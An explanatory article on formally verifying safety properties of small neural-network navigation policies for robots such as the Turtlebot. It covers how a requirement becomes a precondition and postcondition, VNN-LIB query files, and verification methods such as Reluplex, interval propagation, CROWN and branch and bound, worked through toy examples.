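# Formal verification of task-level safety properties for deep reinforcement-learning policies in robot navigation

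## What is a learned navigation policy, and what would it mean to verify one?

A learned navigation policy is a neural network that turns a robot's sensor readings into a choice of movement. Verifying such a policy means using a program either to prove that the network meets a stated requirement on every input in some region or to find an input on which it fails. A typical requirement is that the robot should not drive forward when an obstacle is close in front of it. The networks are small and learn by trial and error in simulation, using a method called deep reinforcement learning. The proof techniques come from formal methods, the branch of computer science that engineers use to show that a program or circuit meets its specification.

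### The robot and its policy

In mapless navigation, the robot has no map and must reach a target using only local sensor readings and the target's relative position. Much of the research uses the Turtlebot 3, a cheap robot measuring about 14 by 18 by 19 centimetres. Its lidar, a laser sensor, measures the distance to the nearest object in each direction it scans. In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) used seven of these readings, 30° apart, to cover the half-circle in front of the robot up to one metre away. Two more numbers give the angle and distance to the target.

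The policy's only input is these nine numbers, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It keeps no record of where the robot has been, so if two places in a room produce the same nine numbers, the robot does the same thing in both.

Inside the network, the numbers pass through two layers of 16 neurons each. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and a constant, and outputs the sum if it is positive or zero if it is not. This last step is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The final layer has three outputs, one each for forward, left and right, and the robot takes the action with the highest value. Forward moves it 5 cm, while left and right turn it 30° on the spot. The sensors then deliver nine new numbers and the cycle repeats. The whole policy consists of 483 numbers, counting one weight for every connection and one constant for every neuron.

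An earlier policy for the same robot had 64 neurons in each layer and five actions. Amir and colleagues reduced both numbers because the smaller network did about as well and was quicker to verify. Other set-ups are larger. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues, 2023) uses 11 lidar readings. *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2023) uses 21, spread around the full circle so that the robot can also detect moving obstacles behind it. Its policy has six actions and layers of 64 neurons. Figures from these papers therefore describe different networks, even where the robot is the same model.

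### Reward and training

Reinforcement learning treats the task as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how each action changes the state, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A state here is the situation of the robot in its arena, of which the policy receives only the sensor readings. Training adjusts the weights of the policy π to make the expected discounted return as large as possible:

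J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and E is the average over runs. Amir and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so a reward that lies 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of its size.

Their reward at each step was three times the reduction in distance to the target, minus 0.001. With distances in metres, a 5 cm step straight towards the target would earn 0.149, and a turn on the spot would lose 0.001, which discourages wasting steps. Reaching the target added 1 and hitting an obstacle subtracted 1. This reward penalises collisions but does not forbid them. The penalty lowers the average reward over the situations that training happens to produce, and a mistake that occurs only in a rare arrangement of obstacles barely changes that average.

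Three training algorithms recur in the experiments:

- DDQN (Double Deep Q-Network) estimates, for each action, the return that would follow from it, and the robot takes the action with the highest estimate.
- Reinforce skips the estimates and adjusts the policy's weights directly, so that actions with high rewards after them become more probable.
- PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) trains a second network, the critic, to estimate returns. It uses those estimates to improve the policy, and it limits how far any one update can change it.

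Policies from Reinforce and PPO assign a probability to each action, and during training the robot draws its action at random from those probabilities. For verification, Amir and colleagues treated these policies as deterministic, like the DDQN policies. They note that this check can detect that a stochastic policy may break a requirement, but it doesn't measure how likely that is.

### Cost and constrained training

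Many researchers prefer to keep safety separate from the reward, in a second signal called the cost. It is usually an indicator that equals 1 if the robot has just collided and 0 otherwise. The simplest way to use the cost is to subtract it from the reward as a penalty, but then someone has to choose the penalty's size. Corsi's doctoral thesis, *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), reviews experiments in which small penalties had little effect on behaviour and large ones outweighed the task reward. The right balance also became harder to find with each requirement the researchers added.

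A constrained Markov decision process replaces the penalty with a limit. The cost has a discounted return of its own, J_C(π), and training looks for the policy with the highest J(π) among those for which J_C(π) stays at or below a threshold L. The usual way to solve this is the Lagrangian method, which folds the constraint back into a single objective:

J(π) − λ · (J_C(π) − L), with λ ≥ 0

Training maximises this expression over π while raising the multiplier λ when the cost exceeds L and lowering it when the cost falls below L. The multiplier therefore acts as an automatically tuned penalty weight. Lagrangian PPO (LPPO) applies this scheme to PPO and is the standard baseline in experiments on safe navigation.

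A threshold is easier to interpret than a penalty weight. If the cost is 0 or 1 at each step, its undiscounted sum over a run, divided by the number of steps, is the share of steps on which the robot broke the rule. But the threshold is seldom zero. Marchesini and colleagues set the threshold for their LPPO baseline to the average cost of a version of PPO trained with a cost penalty. This makes the two methods comparable, but it also allowed LPPO to collide about as often as the penalized PPO.

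Corsi argues that setting the threshold to zero is not enough in practice to make a robot safe. The constraint would hold exactly only for an exact solution of the optimisation problem, whereas reinforcement learning improves a network by small numerical steps and generally ends at an approximate solution. Corsi therefore separates soft constraints from hard ones. For a racing car, following the ideal line around the track is a soft constraint, because the driver may leave it to overtake, while not steering into an obstacle is a hard one. Training can encourage a network to meet soft constraints, but hard constraints need a separate check on the finished network.

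### The verification question

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) writes that check as a triple ⟨f, X, Y⟩, where f is the network. The precondition X is a region of inputs, such as all readings in which the front beam reports a near obstacle. The postcondition Y is a set of outputs, normally those that count as a failure, such as all outputs in which the forward action has the highest value. The verifier must decide whether any input x in X gives an output f(x) in Y.

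If such an input exists, the verifier returns SAT, short for satisfiable, along with one such input as a counterexample. If none exists, it returns UNSAT. Since Y describes the failure, the counterexample is an input that causes the failure, and UNSAT is the proof of safety.

Amir and colleagues give a toy example of a network with two inputs and one output, which should always stay below 7. The precondition allows any input, and the postcondition negates the desired property by requiring an output of 7 or more. A verifier returns SAT and might give the input (0, 2), for which the network outputs 22. Evaluating the network once on that input confirms the counterexample. An UNSAT result cannot be confirmed so quickly because it covers infinitely many inputs, so its reliability depends on the verifier.

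A verifier is sound if it never calls an unsafe network safe. It is complete if, given enough time, it always answers either "safe" or "unsafe"; an incomplete verifier may stop at "unknown". Marabou, the verifier that Amir and colleagues used, is sound and complete, but the problem is NP-complete and the running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Amir and colleagues cut off each query after 12 hours.

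A verifier's code can also be unsound even when its algorithm is sound. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) prove in *Reluplex* that their algorithm, the forerunner of Marabou, is sound and complete. Their implementation used floating-point arithmetic for speed and corrected the accumulated rounding error when it grew too large. They state that this raises confidence in the answers but does not guarantee soundness.

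Papers in this area use SAT and UNSAT in opposite senses. In Katz and colleagues and in Amir and colleagues, SAT means that an input violating the property exists. *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2021) uses SAT to mean that the network respects the property, and UNSAT to mean that it violates the property on at least one input. The 2026 survey has a smaller inconsistency. Its formal definition reserves Y for unsafe outputs, but its navigation example gives the safe condition, that left or right scores higher than forward.

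### Test runs and proofs

Suppose the Turtlebot completes 1,000 test runs without a collision. If the runs are independent samples from one mix of arenas, the collision rate is below about 0.3% per run, with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to further runs from the same mix, and it leaves room for failures that the sample missed. An UNSAT answer, by contrast, rules out a forward command for every input in the region, including combinations of readings that no test arena has produced.

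More testing narrows this gap slowly. Ten values for each of the nine inputs give a billion combinations, and the network could still misbehave between the grid points. Earlier certification work ran an aircraft collision-avoidance system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues judge insufficient to prove the absence of faults in a network with continuous inputs. Corsi and colleagues point to adversarial inputs, tiny changes to an input that drastically alter a network's output. These are hard to find in ordinary tests and don't show up in the average reward or the success rate.

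A deliberate search for failures does better than random runs. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) call this falsification and class it among the methods that give weaker guarantees than verification. Falsification can find a counterexample, but if it finds none, the policy may still be unsafe.

Unlike the proof, test runs exercise the sensors, the motors and long sequences of decisions, and they encounter common situations more often than rare ones. The basic verification query covers one decision of the network and treats every input in the region equally, so a single strange combination of readings is enough for SAT, even if no real room would produce it. Amir and colleagues defend the broad region by arguing that a robot without a map can encounter any arrangement of obstacles, and hence any sensor reading. This assumption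 is reasonable for a robot that will enter unknown buildings, but stricter than necessary for one that will only operate in a single warehouse.

### Chronology

The first networks in this line of work were built for aircraft rather than robots, and they were trained to copy precomputed scores instead of learning by trial and error. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises the aircraft to hold its course or to turn left or right, weakly or strongly. To find the best advice, its designers used dynamic programming to score every action in every state of a known model, and they stored the scores in a table. Even after downsampling, the table took up more than 2 GB, too much for certified avionics. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes training a neural network to reproduce the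 scores in about a thousandth of the space.

The aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues verified resemble a navigation policy in form, since they take in a few measurements and choose among a few manoeuvres. There are 45 networks, each with five inputs, five outputs and 300 ReLU neurons. They were based on a table of intended answers, but a policy learned by trial and error has no such table, so whoever wants to verify it must first decide what it ought to do.

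- February 2017: Katz and colleagues publish Reluplex and apply it to the ACAS Xu networks.
- October 2018: Julian and colleagues set out the compression of the ACAS Xu table in detail.
- 2021: Corsi and colleagues introduce the verifier ProVe and the violation rate, and apply both to mapless navigation.
- May 2022: Amir and colleagues use verification to choose among trained Turtlebot policies.
- February 2023: Marchesini and colleagues turn an estimate of the violation rate into a training penalty.
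- February 2023: Marzari and colleagues present CROP, which collects properties during training.
- April 2023: Corsi joins constrained training and verification in one pipeline.
- August 2023: Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, pose the problem of listing all the safe parts of a precondition.
- April 2025: *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* (2025) uses a map of a policy's unsafe regions to build a layer that corrects its actions.
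- May 2026: *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) pairs constrained training with a check of the finished policy.
- July 2026: the survey by Marzari and colleagues sorts the methods by the kind of guarantee they give and by whether they cover one decision or many.

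## How is a safety requirement written as a property of the network?

For example, a robot should not drive forward when an obstacle is close ahead. A verifier works only with numbers, so someone has to decide which readings indicate an obstacle ahead, how small a reading counts as "close", what values the other inputs may take, and which outputs mean that the robot drives forward. The first three decisions define the precondition, and the last defines the postcondition.

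### From a sentence to intervals

In their 2023 paper on CROP, Marzari and colleagues work through this example for a policy with five lidar readings, x₀ to x₄, each between 0 and 1. Two more inputs, x₅ and x₆, give the distance and heading of the target. The output y₀ is the score for going forward, and y₁ and y₂ are the scores for the two turns. The precondition gives every input an interval:

- x₂ lies in [0, 0.05], so the middle beam hits something very close.
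- x₁ and x₃ lie in [0.03, 0.08], so the beams on either side of it hit something close as well.
- x₀ and x₄ lie in [0.95, 1], so the outermost beams are clear.
- x₅ and x₆ lie in [−1, 1], which is their full range.

These intervals describe a robot facing a broad obstacle with open space on both sides. They exclude a thin post, because the beams next to the middle one would pass the post and return larger readings.

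The target inputs keep their full range because driving into an obstacle is a collision wherever the target is. This range includes the case where the target is directly behind the obstacle and the reward for getting closer favours going forward. If the precondition fixed the target at one position, a proof would cover only that position.

### Forward must not score highest

Marzari and colleagues write the output condition as y₀ < y₁, y₂ and explain it as never selecting forward. Read literally, the formula is stricter than the explanation, because it requires forward to score lower than both turns. If forward scores 2 and the turns score 1 and 3, the robot makes the turn that scored 3. This meets the requirement as explained, but the scores violate the formula because forward outscored the other turn.

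The English sentence corresponds to max(y₁, y₂) > y₀, the condition Marzari and colleagues use in their 2026 survey. It requires at least one turn to score higher than forward. Marchesini and colleagues also print the strict formula, but their procedure for counting violations uses the looser condition. It subtracts the forbidden action's score from every score and records a violation only if no difference is positive.

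The postcondition negates this condition, giving y₀ ≥ y₁ and y₀ ≥ y₂. Negating the strict formula would replace "and" with "or", so the verifier could return SAT because of a harmless turn.

Amir and colleagues add a margin to the comparison, counting a violation only if the score for forward exceeds the next-best score by more than 0.042 for DDQN policies, 1.904 for Reinforce and 4.821 for PPO. The three algorithms produce scores on different scales, so for each one the team sampled about 4,000 decisions, measured the gap between the best and second-best scores, and set the margin to a value larger than 75% of the gaps. These margins make it fairer to compare the algorithms, but they weaken the guarantee that UNSAT provides. A policy that passes may still choose forward in front of an obstacle if the gap is within the margin, as it was in about three quarters of the sampled decisions.

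### How close is too close?

The bound of 0.05 on the middle beam depends on how fast the robot moves and turns. The worst case is a robot moving at top speed, so the bound is the shortest distance at which that robot can still turn away in time, normalised by dividing it by the sensor's range. For example, a robot that travels at up to 0.2 metres per second and needs half a second to turn clear can cover 10 cm in that time, so with a sensor range of one metre the bound would be 0.1.

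Marchesini and colleagues measured 0.05 as the minimum distance at which their Turtlebot could turn at maximum speed and avoid an obstacle in front. Because the readings are scaled, 0.05 means 5 cm if they stop at one metre, but 17.5 cm if they use the lidar's full 3.5-metre range.

Amir and colleagues use the length of their robot's fixed forward step to work out which lidar readings are dangerous. The lidar sits at the centre of the robot's body, so no obstacle can give a reading below 0.135 metres. They found that the smallest reading at which the robot could safely go forward was 0.185 metres, which is exactly one step (0.05 metres) more. The dangerous interval for the front beam is therefore [0.135, 0.185], and a robot that goes forward in this interval collides within two steps.

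If the bound is too small, a policy can pass verification and still drive the robot forward from a distance at which it can no longer turn away. If the bound is too large, the verifier reports violations where going forward was sensible, and a policy that met the property would have trouble with narrow passages.

The intervals for the other inputs also matter. Marchesini and colleagues used violations as a training penalty and compared preconditions with the same interval width for every input to preconditions that left the target unrestricted. The policies performed better with the target unrestricted. Uniform intervals still gave better results than a penalty based only on collisions, so they are useful when nobody knows the task well enough to set each interval separately.

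### Wide and narrow properties

Researchers disagree about how much of the robot's surroundings a precondition should specify. Corsi and colleagues introduced behavioral properties, which express a general rule such as "if there is an obstacle close to the right, never turn right" and leave most inputs unconstrained. They argue that detailed properties need deep prior knowledge of the environment, and that enforcing many strict requirements can make a policy worse at its task. Amir and colleagues instead restrict the precondition to situations where the robot has a safe alternative.

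The table compares three versions of "obstacle ahead, do not go forward". The last column gives the fraction of the network's input-space volume that each precondition covers, calculated from the intervals.

| Source | Front beam | Other beams | Target | Share of input space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marchesini and colleagues, 11 beams | 0 to 0.05 | free | free | 5% |
| Amir and colleagues, 7 beams | 0.135 to 0.185 | 0.2 to 1 | angle free, distance 0.2 to 1 | about 1% |
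| Marzari and colleagues, 5 beams | 0 to 0.05 | neighbours 0.03 to 0.08, outermost 0.95 to 1 | free | about 0.00003% |

A policy rarely satisfies a wide property everywhere, partly because the region includes dead ends. For example, a robot might have only three actions, forward, left and right, with a wide property against each. When obstacles are close on all three sides, every action breaks one of the properties, so no policy can satisfy all three. Corsi and colleagues therefore measure how much of the region violates the property, since a yes-or-no answer would be "no" for almost every policy.

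They also used aircraft collision avoidance to test whether a few wide rules give useful information about safety. They used only two rules, which forbid turning left when an intruder is close on the left and turning right when one is close on the right. A network that broke these rules on about 5% of the region had an estimated collision rate of 0.72%, compared with 0.56% for a network that satisfied 15 detailed properties. This is encouraging for wide properties, although it compares only two networks.

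A violation is much easier to interpret in the narrow version by Amir and colleagues. They require every beam except the one facing the obstacle to read at least 0.2 metres, which leaves the robot enough room to turn. They also place the target at least 0.2 metres away, so that the robot cannot finish in one step. If the network still chooses forward, that is a clear mistake, because the robot could have turned. Two further queries place the close obstacle at the beam 30° left or 30° right of centre, since the robot is wide enough to hit an obstacle there too. Because of these restrictions, the queries do not cover situations with obstacles on several beams at once.

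### Turning on the spot and turning on the move

All three of these collision queries forbid only forward steps. Amir and colleagues' robot turns on the spot, so it can hit an obstacle only by stepping forward. "If there is an obstacle on the left, do not turn left" would be a poor property, because turning left there is harmless and may be necessary to face an opening further to the left.

The same rule is essential for the Turtlebot of Corsi and colleagues. This robot drives at a constant speed, and the network chooses only whether to go straight or to turn left or right at 90° per second. A left turn therefore carries the robot towards whatever is on its left. The two set-ups use the same model of robot and similar sensors, but they need different properties because their actions move the robot differently.

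The six actions of the policy in the CROP experiments include turning while moving and turning on the spot. A rule about left turns for such a policy has to state whether it forbids the first, the second or both. Copying a property from one paper to another robot is unsafe without checking what each output makes the robot do.

### Continuous actions

When a policy outputs quantities, such as a speed and a turning rate, instead of a score for each action, the property limits those quantities directly. Corsi and colleagues give the general form: if every input lies in its interval, then the output y_j lies in [c, d]. For an obstacle straight ahead, the property might require a forward speed of zero or less.

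With continuous actions, unlike discrete ones, the property must specify how fast is too fast, which depends on the distance to the obstacle. One solution is to divide the range of the front beam into slices and write a property for each, with a lower speed limit where the obstacle is closer. Forbidding one exact action would achieve little, because the policy could choose an almost identical one. In a simulated drone task, Marchesini and colleagues therefore treated actions similar to the unsafe one as unsafe too.

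### The file given to the verifier

Verifiers read the network from one file and the property from another. The usual format for the network is ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), and the usual format for the property is VNN-LIB, a text format that borrows its notation from SMT-LIB, the standard language for logic solvers. In version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, names beginning with X stand for inputs and names beginning with Y for outputs. The five-beam property would look like this:

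```
(assert (and (<= 0.95 X0) (<= X0 1.0)))
(assert (and (<= 0.03 X1) (<= X1 0.08)))
(assert (and (<= 0.0 X2) (<= X2 0.05)))
(assert (and (<= 0.03 X3) (<= X3 0.08)))
(assert (and (<= 0.95 X4) (<= X4 1.0)))
(assert (and (<= -1.0 X5) (<= X5 1.0)))
(assert (and (<= -1.0 X6) (<= X6 1.0)))
(assert (>= Y0 Y1))
(assert (>= Y0 Y2))
```

The first seven lines are the precondition and the last two are the failure. Together they describe a counterexample. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) explains this in its rules for the annual contest between verifiers.

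The writer has to negate the requirement by hand, which *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) criticises. This step is easy to get wrong. If someone enters the wanted behaviour instead of its negation, the verifier returns SAT as soon as it finds one input on which the robot turns, which doesn't show that the robot turns on every input. Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey (2024), in *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries*, present a compiler that translates "for every input" statements into VNN-LIB.

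Version 1.0 had no formal grammar, and verifiers came to support incompatible variants of it. Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced a replacement in December 2025. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, set out its grammar and the exact mathematical meaning of a query. Two of the changes matter for robots:

- A query can refer to several copies of the same network, which helps when a property covers several decisions in a row. Users of version 1.0 had to merge the copies into one model file first.
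- A query states which kind of number the verifier should assume. Many verifiers treat the network as if it calculated with exact real numbers, while the robot's computer rounds. Under version 2.0 the writer has to permit this simplification explicitly.

### Why properties are usually boxes

A precondition that gives each network input an independent interval is a box with one dimension per input. Corsi and colleagues note that preconditions can also be polytopes, regions bounded by any set of linear inequalities. Such a precondition could require, for instance, that two neighbouring beams return nearly equal readings.

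Boxes are popular because they simplify verification. The verifier can pass the lower and upper limits of each input through the network one layer at a time. If the result is inconclusive, it can cut one interval in half and apply the same method to the two smaller boxes. The volume of a box is the product of its widths, so the unsafe share of a region is easy to calculate, and a program can draw random test points by choosing each input separately. But the intervals don't capture any connection between inputs, so a box can contain combinations of readings that no real room would produce.

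### Who supplies the knowledge?

The person writing the property must supply the intervals, because neither the network nor the verifier can. According to Marzari and colleagues, that person has to know whether the obstacles move, what shape they have, how large the robot is, and how fast it drives and turns. Marchesini and colleagues reply that in safety-critical work somebody usually has this knowledge. That is plausible for a small wheeled robot, but the knowledge is much harder to get for a walking robot with many joints, where it may be unclear which joint positions lead to a fall. Marchesini and colleagues wrote no properties by hand for their drone.

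A precondition can use only quantities that the network receives as input. The navigation policies described here receive distances but not speeds, so a precondition on a single set of readings cannot distinguish an approaching obstacle from one moving away.

Earlier studies of navigation typically used three to five hand-written properties. A verifier checks only these, so it misses any dangerous situation that they leave out. Marchesini and colleagues counted how many of their hand-written properties applied to each unsafe state that the robot reached in training. The average was below one, so some of these states matched no property. They therefore generated an extra property from each unsafe state.

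The collision queries of Amir and colleagues have a gap of this kind. Suppose the robot squarely faces a wide, flat wall 16 cm away. The middle beam reads 0.16, and the beams 30° to either side read 0.16 / cos 30°, or about 0.185. Each of the three queries allows only one reading below 0.2, so none of them covers this wall, or any such wall closer than about 17.3 cm. A policy could receive UNSAT on all three queries and still drive into the wall. A fourth query, with the three middle beams close and the outer four clear, would cover the wall at 16 cm.

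## How does a verifier decide whether a property holds?

A precondition covers too many inputs for a verifier to try each one, so the verifier uses the structure of the ReLU network instead. Each neuron either passes its sum on or outputs zero, and as long as no neuron switches between the two, the network's outputs are linear functions of its inputs. The main verification methods differ in how they handle these switches.

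### A policy small enough to check by hand

A made-up policy with two inputs is enough to show all of these methods. The distance to the obstacle ahead, d, lies in [0, 0.05], and the angle of the goal, g, lies in [−1, 1]. The policy computes two scores:

turn = 1 + 0.5 ReLU(g) + 0.5 ReLU(−g)

forward = 0.2 + 10d + ReLU(g)

The property holds if turn > forward for every input in the box, so any input in the box where forward ≥ turn violates it. Equivalently, the margin, turn − forward, must be above zero for every input in the box.

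Since ReLU(g) − ReLU(−g) always equals g, the margin of this policy simplifies to 0.8 − 10d − 0.5g. Its lowest value is −0.2, at d = 0.05 and g = 1, so the property is false. Real policies rarely simplify like this. The methods below don't need the simplification, but its result provides a check on their answers.

### Treating each ReLU as two cases

A ReLU is active when it passes its input on and inactive when it outputs zero; at an input of exactly zero, it counts as either. Once every ReLU is fixed as active or inactive, the network, the precondition and the failure are all linear constraints. Linear programming can then quickly find a point that satisfies them or show that there is none.

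For the toy policy, this leaves two cases that matter:

- If g ≥ 0, the failure requires 10d + g + 0.2 ≥ 1 + 0.5g, or 10d + 0.5g ≥ 0.8. The point d = 0.05, g = 1 satisfies this.
- If g ≤ 0, the failure requires 10d + 0.2 ≥ 1 − 0.5g, or 10d + 0.5g ≥ 0.8 again. This is now impossible, because 10d is at most 0.5 and g is not positive.

The other two combinations, with both neurons active or both inactive, occur only at g = 0.

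A network with n neurons has 2ⁿ combinations. The Turtlebot policy of Amir and colleagues has 32 neurons, which gives about 4.3 billion combinations, and an ACAS Xu network with 300 neurons has about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many of these combinations cannot occur under a given precondition, but listing them one by one would still be far too slow.

Reluplex postpones the choice between cases for as long as it can. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, by giving every ReLU separate variables for its input and its output. It first looks for values that satisfy the linear constraints, even if some outputs are not what the ReLU would produce from their inputs. It then repairs these mismatches one at a time.

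On the toy policy, the search might start with d = 0.05, g = 0, and outputs of 1 for ReLU(g) and 0 for ReLU(−g). These values give a forward score of 1.7 and a turn score of 1.5, which is a failure, but they are inconsistent because ReLU(0) is 0. One possible repair is to raise g to 1 to match the output. ReLU(−1) is 0, so the other neuron is still correct, and the algorithm returns SAT with the counterexample d = 0.05 and g = 1, without having split into cases.

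A repair can also violate another constraint, which then needs repair too. To make sure the process ends, Reluplex sometimes has to split a neuron into its two cases. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) notes that many neurons never need this, which is why the method is efficient in practice. Reluplex also derives bounds on each neuron's input, and if these show that the input is always positive or always negative, it can rule out one of the two cases. With these techniques, Katz and colleagues could verify networks ten times as large as earlier methods could handle.

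Marabou succeeded Reluplex, and its 2024 version, Marabou 2, handles fully connected and convolutional networks. Marzari and colleagues classify Marabou under constraint solving and mixed-integer programming. Mixed-integer programming is a form of linear programming in which some variables must be whole numbers, so a variable restricted to 0 or 1 can represent the two cases of a ReLU.

NeuralSAT, another verifier, uses conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), a technique from programs that solve logic puzzles. When a combination of cases leads to a contradiction, NeuralSAT finds and records the cases that caused it, then skips every other combination that contains those same cases.

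### Passing intervals through the network

Interval propagation, the layer-by-layer calculation of lower and upper limits that makes box preconditions convenient, avoids the cases altogether.

In the toy policy, g lies in [−1, 1], so ReLU(g) and ReLU(−g) both lie in [0, 1]. The turn score is therefore between 1 and 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, and the forward score is between 0.2 and 0.2 + 0.5 + 1 = 1.7. To prove the property, the lowest turn score would have to exceed the highest forward score, but 1 is less than 1.7, so the result is undecided.

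These ranges are sound, because no input in the box can produce a score outside them, but they are wider than necessary. The turn score never exceeds 1.5, since ReLU(g) and ReLU(−g) cannot both be 1. Interval propagation treats the two neurons as independent, although both depend on g. The comparison between scores has the same weakness, because it pairs the lowest turn score, which occurs at g = 0, with the highest forward score, which occurs at g = 1. In a deeper network, each layer adds to this excess width.

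Interval propagation is one of the reachability methods, which compute a set guaranteed to contain every possible output. If this set contains no unsafe outputs, the property holds. If the whole set is unsafe, every input in the region is a violation. If only part of the set is unsafe, the method cannot yet decide. For these methods, Marzari and colleagues define a violation as a wholly unsafe set. That definition is too narrow for a yes-or-no check, because the toy policy fails in only one corner of its box.

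### Replacing each ReLU with two lines

Linear relaxation keeps track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. It encloses the bent graph of the ReLU between two straight lines. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give the lines for a neuron whose input x lies between l and u. If l is at least zero, the output is exactly x, and if u is at most zero, the output is exactly 0. If the interval includes both signs, then

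αx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l) / (u − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. The upper line connects the two ends of the graph, and the lower line passes through the bend at zero.

Both neurons of the toy policy have inputs in [−1, 1], so the upper line is 0.5x + 0.5. The margin is

0.8 − 10d − 0.5 ReLU(g) + 0.5 ReLU(−g)

and the aim is to find a linear function that never exceeds it. ReLU(g) has a negative coefficient, so the upper line has to replace it. ReLU(−g) has a positive coefficient, so the lower line, −αg, replaces it. The result is

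margin ≥ 0.55 − 10d − (0.25 + 0.5α)g

This function is lowest at d = 0.05 and g = 1, where it equals −0.2 − 0.5α. Setting α = 1 gives a bound of −0.7, the same as plain intervals give (1 − 1.7), while α = 0 gives −0.2, the true minimum.

A negative bound does not prove that the property fails, because the true margin may be higher than the bound. But it suggests where to look for a counterexample. At d = 0.05 and g = 1, the policy's actual scores are 1.5 for turn and 1.7 for forward, which confirms that this input is a counterexample.

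The benefit is clearer when the property holds, as it does for d in [0, 0.02]. Interval propagation is still inconclusive, because its bounds allow a turn score as low as 1 and a forward score as high as 1.4. Linear relaxation with α = 0 gives a margin of at least 0.55 − 0.2 − 0.25 = 0.1, which proves the property in one step.

For a network with several layers, the verifier works backwards from the output. It starts with the margin, replaces the last layer's ReLUs with lines, inserts the formula for the sums that feed them, and repeats this until only the inputs remain. To replace each ReLU, it needs limits on that neuron's input, which it can find by running the same procedure on the part of the network before that neuron. Li and colleagues compare the computation needed for one backward pass to that needed to calculate a gradient, the routine step in training a network.

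This method, called CROWN, is the basis of the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN. The "alpha" extension tunes the slopes α to raise the bound, and the "beta" extension makes the bounds account for neurons already split into cases. Other verifiers describe the possible outputs with geometric shapes that also preserve connections between neurons. PyRAT and CORA use zonotopes, symmetric shapes with flat sides. nnenum and NNV mainly use star sets, which can represent a ReLU network's outputs exactly if the program splits enough neurons.

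### Splitting the region until every piece is decided

Branch and bound repeatedly splits the region and applies these calculations to each part. After each split, the verifier computes new bounds for both parts, sets aside any part where it has proved the property, and splits the rest again. It returns UNSAT when no parts remain and SAT as soon as it finds a counterexample.

With the toy policy, plain intervals are enough after one cut at g = 0:

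| Part | Turn | Forward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| whole box | 1 to 2 | 0.2 to 1.7 | undecided |
| g from −1 to 0 | 1 to 1.5 | 0.2 to 0.7 | proved |
| g from 0 to 1 | 1 to 1.5 | 0.2 to 1.7 | undecided, then SAT at d = 0.05, g = 1 |

In the negative half, ReLU(g) is always 0, so the forward score cannot exceed 0.7. In the positive half, the ranges still overlap, so the verifier tests individual points. At d = 0.05 and g = 1 the policy drives forward, so the query is SAT. This point is one corner of a triangle of failing inputs, but a SAT answer does not include the triangle's size.

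The choice of cut affects how many parts the search needs. Li and colleagues describe a simple rule that halves the widest interval, and a better one that also considers how strongly each input influences the bound. The better rule scores each input by multiplying the width of its interval by the size of its coefficient in the linear bound. With α = 0, the toy policy's inputs d and g both score 0.5 (10 × 0.05 and 0.25 × 2), so they are equally promising to cut, although the interval for g is 40 times as wide.

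Cutting d at 0.025 also works. Linear relaxation proves the property on the half with smaller distances, with a margin of at least 0.05 for every goal angle, and the other half contains the counterexample. Plain intervals would leave both halves undecided. Better bounds therefore reduce the number of cuts, but they take longer to compute.

A verifier can also split on a neuron, assuming it is active in one branch and inactive in the other. In the toy policy, this makes the same cut at g = 0. In a deeper network, the border between the two cases can cross the input region at an angle or bend, so it can match the network's structure better than a straight cut through a box.

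Input splitting suits networks with few inputs. Halving each of the Turtlebot's nine inputs once gives 512 boxes, but doing the same to the 21 lidar readings in the CROP experiments would give more than two million. Kaulen and colleagues report that PyRAT splits inputs for small networks and neurons for larger ones, while CORA splits both at the same time.

Another advantage of splitting neurons is that it must end. Once every neuron has a fixed case, the network is linear and linear programming gives an exact answer. Input splitting may continue indefinitely if the lowest margin in the region is zero or extremely close to it, because the bounds on the surrounding boxes may stay inconclusive however small the boxes become.

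Navigation properties add a complication, because a robot with two turning actions needs only one of them to score higher than forward. For each box, the verifier has to show either that left scores higher than forward throughout or that right does. If left scores higher than forward in only one half of the box and right does so only in the other, neither statement is true of the whole box, and the verifier has to split it even though the policy is safe everywhere.

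Alpha-beta-CROWN runs its fastest methods first. It begins with an attack, which starts from many random inputs and follows the gradient towards lower margins. If the attack finds no counterexample, the verifier computes bounds once for the whole region. It splits the region into parts only if these bounds are inconclusive. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of parts at the same time. The verifier also keeps searching for counterexamples inside the parts, and it reports an inconclusive result if it reaches its time limit.

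### How hard is the problem?

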